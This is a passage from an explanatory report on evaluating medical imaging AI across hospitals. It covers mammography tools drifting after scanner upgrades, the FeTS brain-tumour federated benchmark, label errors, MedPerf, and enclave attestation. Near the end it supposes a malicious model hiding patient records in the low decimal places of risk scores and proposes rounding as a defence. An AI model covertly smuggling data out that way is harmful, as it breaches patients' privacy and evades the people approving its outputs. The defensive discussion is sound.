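The same service later used Mia in routine screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output. If they cleared a woman whom Mia had flagged, senior readers reviewed her mammogram. These reviews covered 1,345 women, led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

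Having learned from the earlier test, the researchers paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study. But the machines had already moved to software version 1.10, and the study used a newer version of Mia. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but the service could not because of limits on time and governance, so it used thresholds derived from the older images. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. De Vries and colleagues suggest chance variation or the machine software as the reason, and the new version of Mia could also have contributed.

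The 11 extra cancers are good evidence that the tool can help while the machines stay the same. But hospitals can't go years without changing their equipment, and the study did not test what would happen after the next upgrade. The number of cancers that both Mia and the readers missed is also not yet known, because counting them requires three years of follow-up. The University of Glasgow describes a larger UK trial of several AI tools, with 660,000 women and a planned start in autumn 2025.

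### The same problem with other tools

A similar problem appeared in London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran a Google mammography tool silently at 12 sites there in 2023, with thresholds based on images from 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). In roughly the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, about two to three times the first reader's rates. After the team raised the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In their tests on older images, the tool recalled 10.9% of women screened on the Hologic model that Aberdeen used and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor.

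A shift towards lower scores is more dangerous, because too few recalls don't prompt complaints. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial tool on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. At the same threshold of 23 out of 100, the tool flagged 23.5% of women screened on the Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those screened on the Philips machines. On the Philips machines, it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that the human readers had found.

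Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 reduced the misses to eight. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may be unsuitable for the tool even with a threshold set for them. They chose the thresholds on the same images they used for scoring, so results on new images would probably be somewhat worse.

Updating the AI tool can have the same effect as updating the machine. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a comparison of two versions of Lunit's tuberculosis software, in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A new threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but the new version's specificity was then not significantly better than the old version's.

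### When a shortcut is harmless

A shortcut does little harm if the hospital keeps the same machines, uses them for the same kinds of patients, and needs only an average. The invented hospital could use its model to forecast how many pneumonia patients to expect next month, because patients who get a portable X-ray there are more likely to have pneumonia.

The same model is useless for diagnosis, even if nothing at the hospital changes. Its flag shows only that the patient had a portable X-ray, which the doctor already knows, and it misses all 25 pneumonia patients X-rayed on the fixed machine. If the hospital then buys portable machines for its outpatient clinic, the model will flag every outpatient X-rayed on them. It would fail in a similar way at another hospital that uses portable machines differently.

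Some shortcuts that work at every hospital are still dangerous. Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors had put in to treat it. A model that relies on the tube could pass a test at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who need the diagnosis and don't yet have a tube.

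Mia could have produced the Aberdeen results without using a shortcut. It could have based its scores on the right parts of the breast and still scored sharper images higher.

### What a hospital can check alone

A hospital can start by finding out which software its imaging machines run. Most medical images have a header that records the machine's model and software version. Mackenzie and colleagues collected headers from 498 UK mammography systems and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model within 14 months. Image processing settings also varied, and one screening unit had its own settings. Each manufacturer stores those settings in a different part of the header, so a hospital may need help from its medical physicists to find them.

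The hospital can then split the tool's results by machine and software version. Recall rates are the quickest check, because they don't depend on knowing who has cancer. If a rate jumps from 10% to 30%, results from a hundred women are enough to show it. The hospital should plot each machine separately, because an average would blur upgrades made on different dates, and it should plot the human readers' rate too. If both rates rise, the patients may have changed, while a rise in the tool's rate alone suggests a change in the images or the software. Small drifts are harder to see against large weekly swings like those Kelly and colleagues found in London.

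It takes much longer to detect that a system is missing cancers. Routine screening found cancer in five of the 839 women screened on Aberdeen's fifth machine. Mia flagged all five, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on that machine runs from 48% to 100%.

To look for a shortcut, the hospital should calculate the AUROC separately for ward patients, emergency patients and outpatients, and examine patients who break the usual pattern, such as those with a collapsed lung and no chest tube. The cleanest test of a software upgrade would be to process the same raw images with both versions and compare the scores, but hospitals rarely keep raw mammograms for long. De Vries and colleagues suggest monitoring with realistic artificial breasts, which a hospital could scan before and after an upgrade.

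### What needs another hospital's images

Splitting the hospital's images into groups will not expose a cue that every image shares. If all the X-rays come from one make of machine with one processing style, the hospital has no others to compare them with. It also cannot learn from its own archive how the tool will behave on a machine it has not yet bought.

Another hospital that already uses that machine can answer the question without sending images. It can run the same version of the tool and return histograms of the scores, like those suggested for the sepsis models, with a separate set for each software version. The comparison is more useful if the other hospital's equipment differs in a known way, because two hospitals with the same machines and settings may share the cue.

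If the tool does worse there, the hospitals still have to find out why. Zech and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the patients, the labels and the machines, even with images from three hospital systems.

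## The FeTS challenge: 41 models sent to 32 hospitals

In 2022 the organisers of a research competition, the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, sent 41 AI models to 32 hospitals and research centres on six continents. Each site ran the models on brain scans that stayed on its own servers, and sent back scores. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. No earlier competition had reported a hospital test on this scale. Every site received identical models and followed one protocol, which removes several of the differences that made the sepsis results hard to compare. But the organisers saw no more than half of the scans, which limited what they could learn from a low score.

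The competition also included a contest in federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together by exchanging its weights instead of their records. The organisers simulated that contest on a single computer, and only the federated evaluation took place in real hospitals.

### Outlining a brain tumour

The models' task was to outline glioblastomas, aggressive brain tumours that kill half of patients within about eight months. Doctors use the outline to plan surgery and radiotherapy, and drawing it by hand is slow.

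Each patient had four MRI scans from before surgery, including one after an injection of contrast dye. A model classifies every voxel, a cube of tissue one millimetre across, as tumour or not. The competition scored models on three regions, each inside the next. The enhancing tumour is the part that turns bright after the injection. The tumour core adds dead tissue and is roughly what a surgeon removes. The whole tumour adds the swollen and infiltrated tissue around the core.

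Teams trained their models on 1,251 public cases from the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge, an older competition that collects scans in one place. Five teams entered the hospital test. The organisers added 36 models from the 2021 BraTS competition, all trained on the same images.

### What the organisers sent

Each team submitted its model in a container, a file that holds a program together with the other software it needs. A container should run the same way on any suitable computer, so hospital staff do not have to install each model's software by hand. Most of the preparation went into making sure the containers did run the same way. The teams used a container format called Docker, which some hospitals' IT departments did not allow, so the organisers converted every submission to another format, Singularity.

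The organisers then ran each container in an isolated system at the German Cancer Research Center. This protected the hospitals from malicious code, since outsiders' programs would be running alongside patient records. It also tested whether each model could process a few training cases within set memory and time limits. The organisers uploaded the containers that passed.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, unlike those of Epic's second sepsis model. Two hospitals' scores for the same model could therefore differ because of their scans, patients or labels, but not because the hospitals had different versions of it.

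### What ran at each hospital

The hospitals first had to put their scans into the same format. Shared software aligned each patient's four scans to a standard brain template, converted them to one-millimetre voxels and removed the skull from the images.

Each hospital then needed reference outlines to compare the models' outlines with. The methods section of *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes the procedure the organisers asked hospitals to follow. Three models already trained on BraTS data would each draw an outline, software would merge the three, and the hospital's own experts would correct the result. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge* that experts at different hospitals tend to draw differently even when they follow the same written instructions, and that starting from the same software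 would push them towards a common style.

MedPerf, an open-source testing platform, then ran each container on the prepared scans and compared its outlines with the reference ones. The test set had 2,625 patients, more than four times as many as the BraTS test set. They came from 24 sites that had supplied no training data and eight that belonged to BraTS.

### What came back

The hospitals returned scores for each patient, tumour region and model. For the patients whose data stayed at the hospitals, the organisers received neither the scans nor the outlines the models drew. They later published all the scores, with numbers in place of the hospitals' names. Readers can therefore recalculate medians or rank the models differently, which they could not do with only a single average per hospital.

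The main score was the Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{voxels in both outlines}}{\text{voxels in the expert's outline} + \text{voxels in the model's outline}}$$

A score of 1 means that the outlines are identical, and 0 means that they do not overlap. If an expert marks 1,000 voxels as tumour, the model marks 900, and 800 are in both, the score is 2 × 800 / (1,000 + 900), or 0.84. The table gives other invented examples, which assume that tumours are round.

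| Case | Expert's voxels | Model's voxels | Voxels in both | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 0.84 |
| Model misses a separate spot of 50 voxels | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 0.97 |
| Outline 1 mm too wide, tumour 20 mm across | 4,189 | 5,575 | 4,189 | 0.86 |
| Outline 1 mm too wide, tumour 40 mm across | 33,510 | 38,792 | 33,510 | 0.93 |
| Expert's outline left empty by mistake | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

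Missing a separate spot of tumour could matter a lot to the patient, but it hardly lowers the Dice score. The same one-millimetre error lowers the score twice as much on the smaller tumour. A hospital that sees smaller tumours will therefore get lower Dice scores from a model whose errors are the same size, much as a hospital with less sepsis gets a lower PPV.

The organisers also measured the distance between the two boundaries, using the 95th percentile so that a few stray voxels would not determine the result. If the missed spot in the table lay 30 millimetres from the main tumour, this distance would be about 30 millimetres, because the spot makes up roughly an eighth of the expert's boundary, more than the 5% that the measure ignores. A hospital that reports only Dice scores would miss this failure.

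### Good medians and uneven hospitals

The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most hospitals. Most models did well at most sites compared with human experts, whose outlines of the same tumour have a Dice score of about 0.83 with each other. For a typical patient at a typical hospital, the best models seem about as good as a second expert.

That comparison may make the models look better than they are. Experts at many of the hospitals were correcting outlines drawn by software trained on the same public cases as the competing models. If an expert fixed only the clear mistakes, the rest of the software's outline stayed in the label, and a similar model would tend to match it. One of the three programs that drew the first outlines was nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation method. Seven of the ten top-ranked models used nnU-Net, compared with two of the other 31. It may simply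 be a better method, but the scores are also consistent with the labels having favoured it.

Scores fell at some hospitals. Zenk and colleagues singled out four (numbers 10, 11, 16 and 30) and found that the drops were most common for the enhancing tumour and the tumour core, the smaller regions, where an error of a given size lowers the score more. Average scores fell moderately, but the outlines for some patients were very poor.

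Those individual failures occurred both at hospitals that had supplied training data and at new ones. Training on a hospital's own scanners does not help a model much with a patient whose brain looks unusual for some other reason, though it is generally reasonable for a hospital to expect a model trained on its own scanners and patients to be safe there.

The leading models scored about the same within any one hospital, but each model's scores varied much more between hospitals. For a hospital choosing software, the ranking therefore matters less than a test on its own scans. When all the good models do badly at the same hospital, the cause is probably something that affects them all. It could be the hospital's scanners, patients or labels, or a gap in the training data, since all 41 models learned from the same cases.

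### How the organisers ranked the models

The organisers ranked the models separately at each hospital and then averaged the ranks, so a small hospital counted as much as a large one. This suits a test of whether a model works in many places. If they had pooled the patients, results at the few largest hospitals would have determined the winner, and a model that failed at several small ones could still have come first.

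The five teams that entered in 2022 did worse than the older models. Their best entry would have come seventh in the combined ranking. Only one team had designed its model to cope with differences between hospitals. That model recalculated some of the network's internal averages for each new patient, and it came ninth. One entry is too few to show whether such methods help, which was one of the questions the competition was meant to study.

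### What the test cost

Computing was a small part of the effort. Together, the 41 models took 86 hours to process 100 patients on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model per patient. The average hospital had 82 patients, so it would have needed roughly three days on the same hardware.

Setting up the software across all the sites took several weeks. The organisers began with a few hospitals and noted the common problems. Each site then ran a reference model on toy cases and on its own scans before the real test. Many things still went wrong, because every hospital had different computers. The organisers could not log in to repair faults themselves, so they asked for log files, suggested fixes by email or video call and waited for someone at the hospital to try them. Zenk and colleagues found that communication slowed the work far more than computing did.

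Some faults were not fixed in time. Several hospitals' graphics processors could not run some of the converted 2021 models, and five sites completed only part of the test. The organisers left four sites out of the ranking because too many scores were missing. The 2022 entries avoided this problem because the organisers had recommended a standard base for their containers, which ran at every site. Future tests could avoid most of these gaps by requiring such a base from the start.

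A group starting from nothing would probably take longer to set up. The FeTS hospitals came from a network that had already worked together on a federated learning project with 71 sites and 6,314 patients. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022) describes that project, which involved interviews with hospitals' security officers, network tests and many emails and calls. Even an established network needs upkeep, since staff leave and hospitals replace their computers.

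Zenk and colleagues suggest running such tests after an ordinary competition on a smaller, central set of scans. The hospitals could then receive only the best models. The leading models performed so similarly that testing five would have shown most of what testing 41 did about the differences between hospitals. But this would mainly reduce computing and compatibility problems, because somebody would still have to set up and support every site.

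### Errors in the reference outlines

After the competition, 16 hospitals were able to share some of the test cases, from 1,201 patients, with the organisers. One organiser checked them and found major errors in 125, or 10.4%. Some reference outlines were empty, full of noise or badly drawn. Some scans were duplicates, and in others the software had misaligned the images or removed the skull wrongly.

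The median number of errors per hospital was five and the average was nearly eight, so a few hospitals must have had many more than the rest.

Such errors can look like failures of the model. Suppose a model would score 0.9 on each of a hospital's 100 patients, but ten of the reference outlines are empty by mistake. The model scores 0 on those ten patients whatever it draws, so its average falls to 0.81, while its median stays at 0.9. If the hospital returns only the average, the organisers will wrongly conclude that the model is worse there.

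Other errors in the reference outlines can hide a model's failure. Blood from a bleed in or around the tumour appears bright on the scan taken after the dye, and in 43 cases the reference outline wrongly included it as enhancing tumour. A careful reader can tell the difference because blood is also bright on the scan taken before the dye. The public training cases contain the same mistake, and a model that has learned it will agree with the incorrect reference outlines.

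Zenk and colleagues removed the 125 cases from their final analysis, and the results did not change significantly. They suggest this may be because the training set contains similar errors. The bad labels affected the models in similar ways, which supports the ranking, but the scores are harder to trust because a model can score highly by repeating a common human mistake.

The organiser did not count disputes over the edge of the tumour core as errors. Part of the core may not brighten after the dye, which makes it hard to tell from the swollen tissue around it. Another 46 cases may involve this kind of dispute. Two competent experts could follow the same instructions and outline these cases differently, so checking would not produce one correct answer.

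### Labels that nobody outside can check

The organisers could inspect fewer than half of the test cases. At the same error rate, about 150 of the other 1,400 or so would have bad labels. The true rate could be higher or lower, because hospitals that can share scans may differ from those that cannot, and readers cannot determine it from the results.

This kind of problem went unnoticed during training in the earlier 71-site project. One hospital, Site 48, had supplied 46 cases with faulty labels, and the researchers discovered this only when they later looked for hospitals with unusually low scores. They then found similar errors in the labels of a small sample of scans that Site 48 had shared. Without that sample, they could not have told whether the model or the labels had caused the low score.

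Hospitals can partly remedy this problem without sharing records. Zenk and colleagues took the model that won the 2021 BraTS competition and sorted the cases by how well its outlines agreed with the reference outlines. The fifth of cases with the lowest agreement contained 54.4% of the major label errors. With 1,201 cases, checking about 240 would find 68 of the 125 errors. More than one in four of the checked cases would have a bad label, compared with one in ten in a random sample. A hospital can run this check on its own computers and have its own radiologist review the flagged cases.

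It would still miss 57 errors, nearly half, including many of the cases in which the model and the expert made the same mistake, such as including blood. The hospital also should not simply delete the cases with low agreement, because nearly three quarters of them have no major labelling error and some will be real failures of the model. Deleting them would raise the model's score by removing the patients on whom it performs worst.

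Even if a radiologist corrects the labels by hand, the check favours models that resemble the one used for sorting, because only that model's disagreements with the experts get a second look. A hospital could reduce this bias by also checking a random sample. A second expert could outline 30 patients without seeing the first expert's outlines or any made by software, and the hospital could report the Dice score between the two experts. Outsiders could use that score to judge how far to trust the hospital's labels, without any scan leaving the hospital.

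*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* suggests automatic warnings inside each hospital when its scores are unusually low. Keeping the warnings local would avoid revealing more about the patients than necessary, and would alert the only people who can open the scans.

### Why the models failed

The organisers could study failures only in the test cases they held centrally, where they found a few patterns. Some models marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling from the tumour. Some missed small spots of enhancing tumour separate from the main one, an error that barely affects the Dice score. In the tumour core, models sometimes marked seemingly random patches as dead tissue. The organisers confirmed by eye that many individual failures were not just differences of opinion between experts.

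They could not do the same for patients whose scans stayed at the hospitals. Zenk and colleagues explain that finding the causes of failure requires details of the patients and scanners, or the images and the models' outlines, and hospitals often withhold these for privacy. The competition therefore showed that hospital 16 had low scores, but not why.

Hospitals could return some of these details with little risk. The scanner's make, magnet strength and software version describe equipment, and the software version explained the jump in recall rates in Aberdeen. Tumour size would help to distinguish difficult cases from poor performance. Exact ages are riskier, because glioblastoma is rare. A hospital could instead send average scores for broad age groups, as long as each group had enough patients.

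The organisers would have to choose these details before the test, so this works only for causes they already suspect. Nobody would have thought to ask hospitals which scans showed old blood, because noticing that kind of pattern requires looking at the failures. Where the images cannot leave the hospital, a radiologist there could describe each of the ten worst cases in a sentence or two, and the organisers could compare the descriptions across hospitals. This would take about an hour of an expert's time, which is little compared with the weeks of setup.

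### Later competitions

The organisers did not repeat the hospital test in the next edition. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in federated learning alone, which ran on a single machine "without the hurdle of real-world deployment". The test set had 570 BraTS cases, about a fifth of the number in the 2022 hospital test. This was a sensible design for the contest's aim of comparing training methods, but it produced no new evidence about how the models perform on scans that hospitals cannot release.

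The next edition, planned for 2027, will also use a simulator. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of more than 3,500 patients and a second task, which is to tell glioma (the group of tumours that includes glioblastoma) from meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining). Of the 26 training sites, 18 supplied only one of the two types, so a model could do well in training by recognising the site, as the pneumonia models could. The organisers' new boundary measure counts two boundaries as matching if they lie within a small distance of each other, so slight imprecision in an expert's drawing does not lower the model's score. The simulator's software can also run at separate hospitals, which Tang and colleagues mention as a route to later tests outside the simulator.

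## MedPerf: a shared platform for testing without moving records

The FeTS organisers sent out their models through MedPerf, an open-source platform for testing medical AI on records that stay with their owners. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, developed it so that each new test would not need its own software, rules and contracts. In August 2026, MLCommons and Google launched a version that also hides the model from the hospital, but the hospital has to move its encrypted records to Google's computers to use it.

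### Who does what

Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, divide the work among four parties.

| Party | Who it might be | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark committee | Clinicians, regulators, patient groups, the organisers of a competition | Designs the test, decides who takes part, controls access to the combined results |
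| Data owner | A hospital, medical practice or insurer | Prepares and labels its records, runs the models, approves the results |
| Model owner | A company or research group | Packages its model and sees how it scored |
| Platform provider | MLCommons or a similar body | Runs the server and the user accounts |

One organisation can hold several of these roles, so a model owner may sit on the committee that tests its own product. If the committee's rules allow it, the owner can also decide whether others see its results. Although the platform makes a test repeatable, it does not ensure that the test is independent. A hospital reading a published result should check who sat on the committee and whether any vendor could keep a bad score private.

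### One test from start to finish

The committee first defines the patients, the labelling method and the measures, then supplies three containers, the same kind of sealed software package that the FeTS teams used. One prepares the records, one holds a sample model, and one calculates the scores. A MedPerf administrator must approve the test before anyone can join. Model owners package their models in the same format and run them through the test on their own computers to check that they work. The committee then decides which models to admit.

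Suppose a hospital joins a test of tools that look for lung clots. It makes a decision at each step:

1. The hospital runs the preparation container on its own scans. The software converts them to a common format and looks for damaged files, and the hospital's radiologists label them. The hospital checks that its legal and ethical rules allow this use.
2. The software calculates summary statistics about the scans and shows them to the hospital, which decides whether to upload them. The committee then accepts or rejects the dataset.
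3. The hospital downloads each model, reviews it for safety and approves the run.
4. The model makes its predictions, and the scoring container compares them with the labels and writes a results file.
5. A member of staff reads the file and decides whether to upload it. The committee's policy determines who sees it after that.

The server never holds the scans or the models. It keeps a register of who holds which datasets and models, along with hashes, short codes calculated from files. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file, so the committee can confirm that every hospital ran the same model on the dataset it had registered. Hashes do not show whether the labels are right, which was the main doubt about the FeTS results.

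The hospital's approval is a stronger safeguard at some steps than at others. Staff can check a results file of ten numbers, but nobody can tell whether a neural network is safe by reading its weights. The stronger protection at step 3 is a set of restrictions in the platform's first description, *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021). New code runs without network access and can open only some of the hospital's files, so a malicious model could send data out only through the results.

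Step 5 also lets a hospital withhold an embarrassing score. The committee can see that a registered dataset has no result, but it cannot tell whether the reason was privacy, a technical fault or a bad score.

### The pilot studies

Besides the FeTS challenge, Karargyris and colleagues report four pilot studies. The first tested models on outlining brain tumours, and the second on outlining the pancreas. Both used public data, with each collection standing in for a hospital. The third used private surgical videos, and models had to recognise the stage of surgery each one showed. In the fourth, the team ran MedPerf in the cloud on a public set of chest X-rays from Stanford.

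These pilots tested the platform more than the models. They showed that the same workflow could handle scans and video, on hospital computers and in the cloud. Only the surgical study used private records, so the pilots give little evidence of how hard it is to persuade a hospital to take part. Users complained that the documentation was sparse and that the software recorded too little about errors, which made faults slow to fix. Committees also had to inspect datasets by hand before accepting them, because the platform provided so little information about each one.

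A later brain-tumour study used MedPerf on a larger scale. According to MLCommons, 51 institutions had joined by August 2024, and preparing the data was a major bottleneck. Each institution had its own expert mark the tumours, and the experts' experience varied. In response, MLCommons added automatic checks and models that draw a first outline. Labels based on these outlines may favour similar models, a risk already seen in FeTS.

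For the evaluation stage of that study, MLCommons added a browser interface for people who do not write code. Seven sites used it to test one model on 1,568 scans. The lead investigator, Evan Calabrese, said the sites worked in their own time "without any significant support delays". This account comes from MLCommons' own announcement, and the sites had only one model to test, compared with 41 in the FeTS challenge. Still, a simpler interface is a sensible way to reduce the back-and-forth that slowed that challenge.

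### Two tools for a hospital working alone

MedPerf needs a committee and several hospitals, but a hospital that only wants to test one tool can use FAIVOR, a simpler Dutch system that downloads a model from a registry, runs it inside the hospital and calculates measures such as PPV. In *FAIVOR*, Slob, Akhmad and colleagues demonstrate the system on a model that predicts whether rectal cancer will disappear after treatment. FAIVOR accepts only data in tables, so it could suit a sepsis score but not an X-ray tool. It also cannot yet upload results to the registry, so hospitals would have to compare their results some other way.

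Ramwala, Lowry and colleagues (2024) built a cloud system for testing imaging tools, described in *ClinValAI*. The vendor's container runs on scans in the hospital's own cloud storage, and the vendor never gets access to the scans. The system rejects damaged or unsuitable images before the test and afterwards checks for patients without a score.

Ramwala and colleagues used MedPerf to test Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk from a mammogram, on 26,449 exams from the University of Washington. Mirai's AUROC for cancer within five years was 0.70, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 in seven earlier groups of patients. When the researchers left out cancers diagnosed within six months, which a radiologist might already have been able to see, the AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 in the earlier groups with the same exclusion. Much of the apparent gap between Washington and the other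 groups therefore came from cancers that were probably already present.

### Protecting the vendor's model

Sending the model to the records protects the patients in those records but exposes the vendor's model. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge this and also warn that someone holding a model may be able to reconstruct some of the records used to train it. A test at one hospital could then compromise the privacy of patients at another hospital whose records trained the model.

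Contracts give vendors some protection. MedPerf's standard terms are meant to forbid reverse engineering. A shared template could also save some of the months that hospitals often spend on each data agreement. ClinValAI supports licence files that let a vendor control who may use its container. But the trial used Mirai, which is open source, so it did not show whether licence files would reassure a commercial vendor. MedPerf can also test a model that stays on the vendor's servers, but then the records leave the hospital.

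None of these options stops a determined person who controls the computer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that even if the owner encrypts a model on disk and during transfer, an ordinary computer has to decrypt it in memory to run it, and whoever controls the machine can read it there. The same is true of patient records on someone else's machine.

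A trusted execution environment, or enclave, closes this gap by using a processor that encrypts everything the program keeps in memory, with keys that the machine's owner cannot obtain. The version of MedPerf launched in August 2026 uses Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics chips that both do this. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that neither the hospital, the other participants nor Google can see the records or the model's code during a test. Encryption need not slow the tests much. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, software and configuration changes made encrypted runs of language models almost as fast as ordinary ones.

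### What attestation proves

A hospital cannot look inside an enclave, so it needs another way to know what is running there. The method is called attestation, and in a typical set-up it works like this:

1. The hospital encrypts its records, uploads them and keeps the key.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
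4. A key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the software the hospital approved.
5. If both are right, the service releases the key, and the enclave decrypts the records.

The model owner can protect its weights in the same way. According to Google Cloud, other companies' systems can also check the attestation, so a hospital could keep its key with Amazon without Google ever holding it.

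Attestation proves that particular software is running, unaltered, on a genuine chip with encryption switched on, but not that the software is accurate or harmless. In an ordinary MedPerf test, the hospital's security staff can examine the model's container, but in the new version they cannot see the model's code and must approve its hash without reading it. They have to rely on the committee's review and on the limits that the surrounding software places on the model.

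The hospital may also lose the ability to investigate failures. When a tool runs on the hospital's own computer and misses a clot, a radiologist can open the scan and see what the tool marked. If the enclave returns only sensitivity and specificity, nobody can do this. A committee could avoid the problem by having the enclave send each hospital the predictions for its own patients. Vendors may object that a competitor could train a copy of the model on those predictions, but a few hundred cases would not be enough to train a good one.

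Google has also used this technology to test one of its own models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which outside evaluators ran secret safety questions on a Gemini model. The evaluators did not see the model's weights, and Google did not see the questions. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The Gemini tests are therefore better evidence that organisations will trust enclaves with real secrets. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chips to protect their questions from Google. A hospital would be in the same position if it tested a Google mammography tool on Google's cloud.

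### What the parties still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the companies that design and make the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists this as a limitation of attestation. If someone stole a manufacturer's signing keys, a fake enclave could pass every check.

They also have to trust that the hash covers everything that matters. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features, it found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded some settings after it had calculated the hash. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used them to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how Meta fixed the problems. MedPerf's software is different and may not have these flaws, but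 the audit shows that software mistakes can make an enclave insecure even when its chips are sound.

Researchers keep finding new ways to extract information from enclaves, for example by measuring how long operations take. *Attestable Audits* (2025) points out that a hash covering the enclave's basic software lets users reject a version once someone finds a flaw in it. This protects later tests but not the ones already run.

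### Are the records still local?

A MedPerf test on Google's cloud moves medical data off the hospital's premises, although MLCommons describes MedPerf as a system in which that data "never leaves the premises of data providers". In an earlier trial with Intel and the University of Notre Dame, MLCommons treated records inside an enclave as not having left the hospital, wherever the enclave was. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the hospital wanted to keep its records on site.

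An enclave may protect records from other readers better than the hospital's own servers do. Administrators can often open files on those servers, while only approved software can read files in an enclave. Google Cloud says that even the cloud provider cannot read data protected this way. Many hospitals already keep records in the cloud without enclaves, and Ramwala and colleagues recommend the cloud for testing because a hospital can rent large computers for a short time.

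Some specialists are more cautious. In *Move fast, make shit*, a blog on confidential computing, deeglaze argues that customers still have to trust their cloud host, "because there is no unbreakable system, especially with physical access". On this view, an enclave makes an attack more expensive and easier to discover but does not rule it out. The hospital also gives up some control. If someone finds a flaw in the chips next year, the hospital may be unable to tell whether anyone exploited it during the test.

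The cautious view seems right about the technology, but the risk is probably small compared with ordinary ones such as stolen passwords. The stronger reason for caution is legal. In the United States, a cloud company that stores a hospital's encrypted records counts as its business associate under HIPAA even if the company does not hold the key, so the hospital needs a contract with it. Good security also does not give a hospital a legal basis for sharing records, as the Royal Free case showed.

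A hospital could run an enclave in its own building, which would keep the records local and still hide the model. The hospital would have to buy suitable chips, and the vendor would have to worry about the hospital's physical access to them.

### One model, 95% and 63%

Mitchell reports that a model in the brain-tumour work was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another. The article does not name the model, the institutions or the study, so readers cannot check what "accuracy" meant.

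That matters because accuracy, the share of all patients the tool gets right, depends heavily on how common the condition is. A tool that never flags anyone is 95% accurate where 5% of patients have the condition and 63% accurate where 37% do. The difference between the two figures could also come from different scanners or from faulty labels at one hospital, as happened at Site 48 in the earlier brain-tumour project. The example illustrates why tools should be tested in more than one place, but it is not evidence about any particular tool.

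A reader could quickly rule out the first explanation if hospitals published the four counts behind each figure (true and false positives, true and false negatives), and could begin to check the second if they split scores by scanner. But each extra number a hospital publishes reveals a little more about its patients.

### What results can reveal

Test results contain far less information than the weight updates exchanged in federated learning, as Karargyris and colleagues argue, but that does not make every result safe to publish.

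Small counts are the most common problem. If a hospital reports that its tool found 27 of 30 clots, and a week later reports 27 of 31, the tool missed a clot in a new patient. A colleague who knows that only one person had a chest scan that week can tell that this person had a clot. Breaking the results down by age or ethnic group creates more small counts, even if the hospital publishes only once.

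Some organisations therefore ban publishing small counts. The agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not let researchers publish counts from 1 to 10. Under that rule the hospital could not report 27 of 30, because anyone could work out that the tool missed three. The rule would hide the number of missed cases at nearly every small hospital, and that is the most important thing to measure in a local test.

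A full ROC curve can reveal much more. An exact curve moves up one step for each patient with the condition and sideways one step for each patient without it. If the hospital publishes the threshold at each step and no two patients share a score, the curve lists every patient's score and diagnosis. Anyone who learns one patient's score, perhaps from a letter that quotes it, can look up whether that patient had a clot. The attacker needs only that score, whereas the attack that Sun and colleagues describe requires knowing almost every diagnosis. Publishing counts in wide bands of scores instead prevents this, provided each band holds enough patients.

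Scores for individual patients are the most useful results and the hardest to protect. The FeTS organisers could publish theirs at fairly low risk, since a Dice score means little to someone without the scan. Adding each patient's age, sex and scan date would be much riskier, because an acquaintance could use them to find the patient's row.

A malicious model could also leak records through individual scores. It could hide part of a patient's record in the last decimal places of a risk score, and a person approving a file of 10,000 scores would not notice. Rounding the scores to whole percentages removes most of the room for hidden data. Rounding is more important in an enclave, where the hospital cannot inspect the model's code.

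### Adding noise to the counts

Random noise of the kind that Sun and colleagues added to their counts can put a mathematical limit on what results reveal. This guarantee is called differential privacy. A method of publishing results, $M$, satisfies the definition if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

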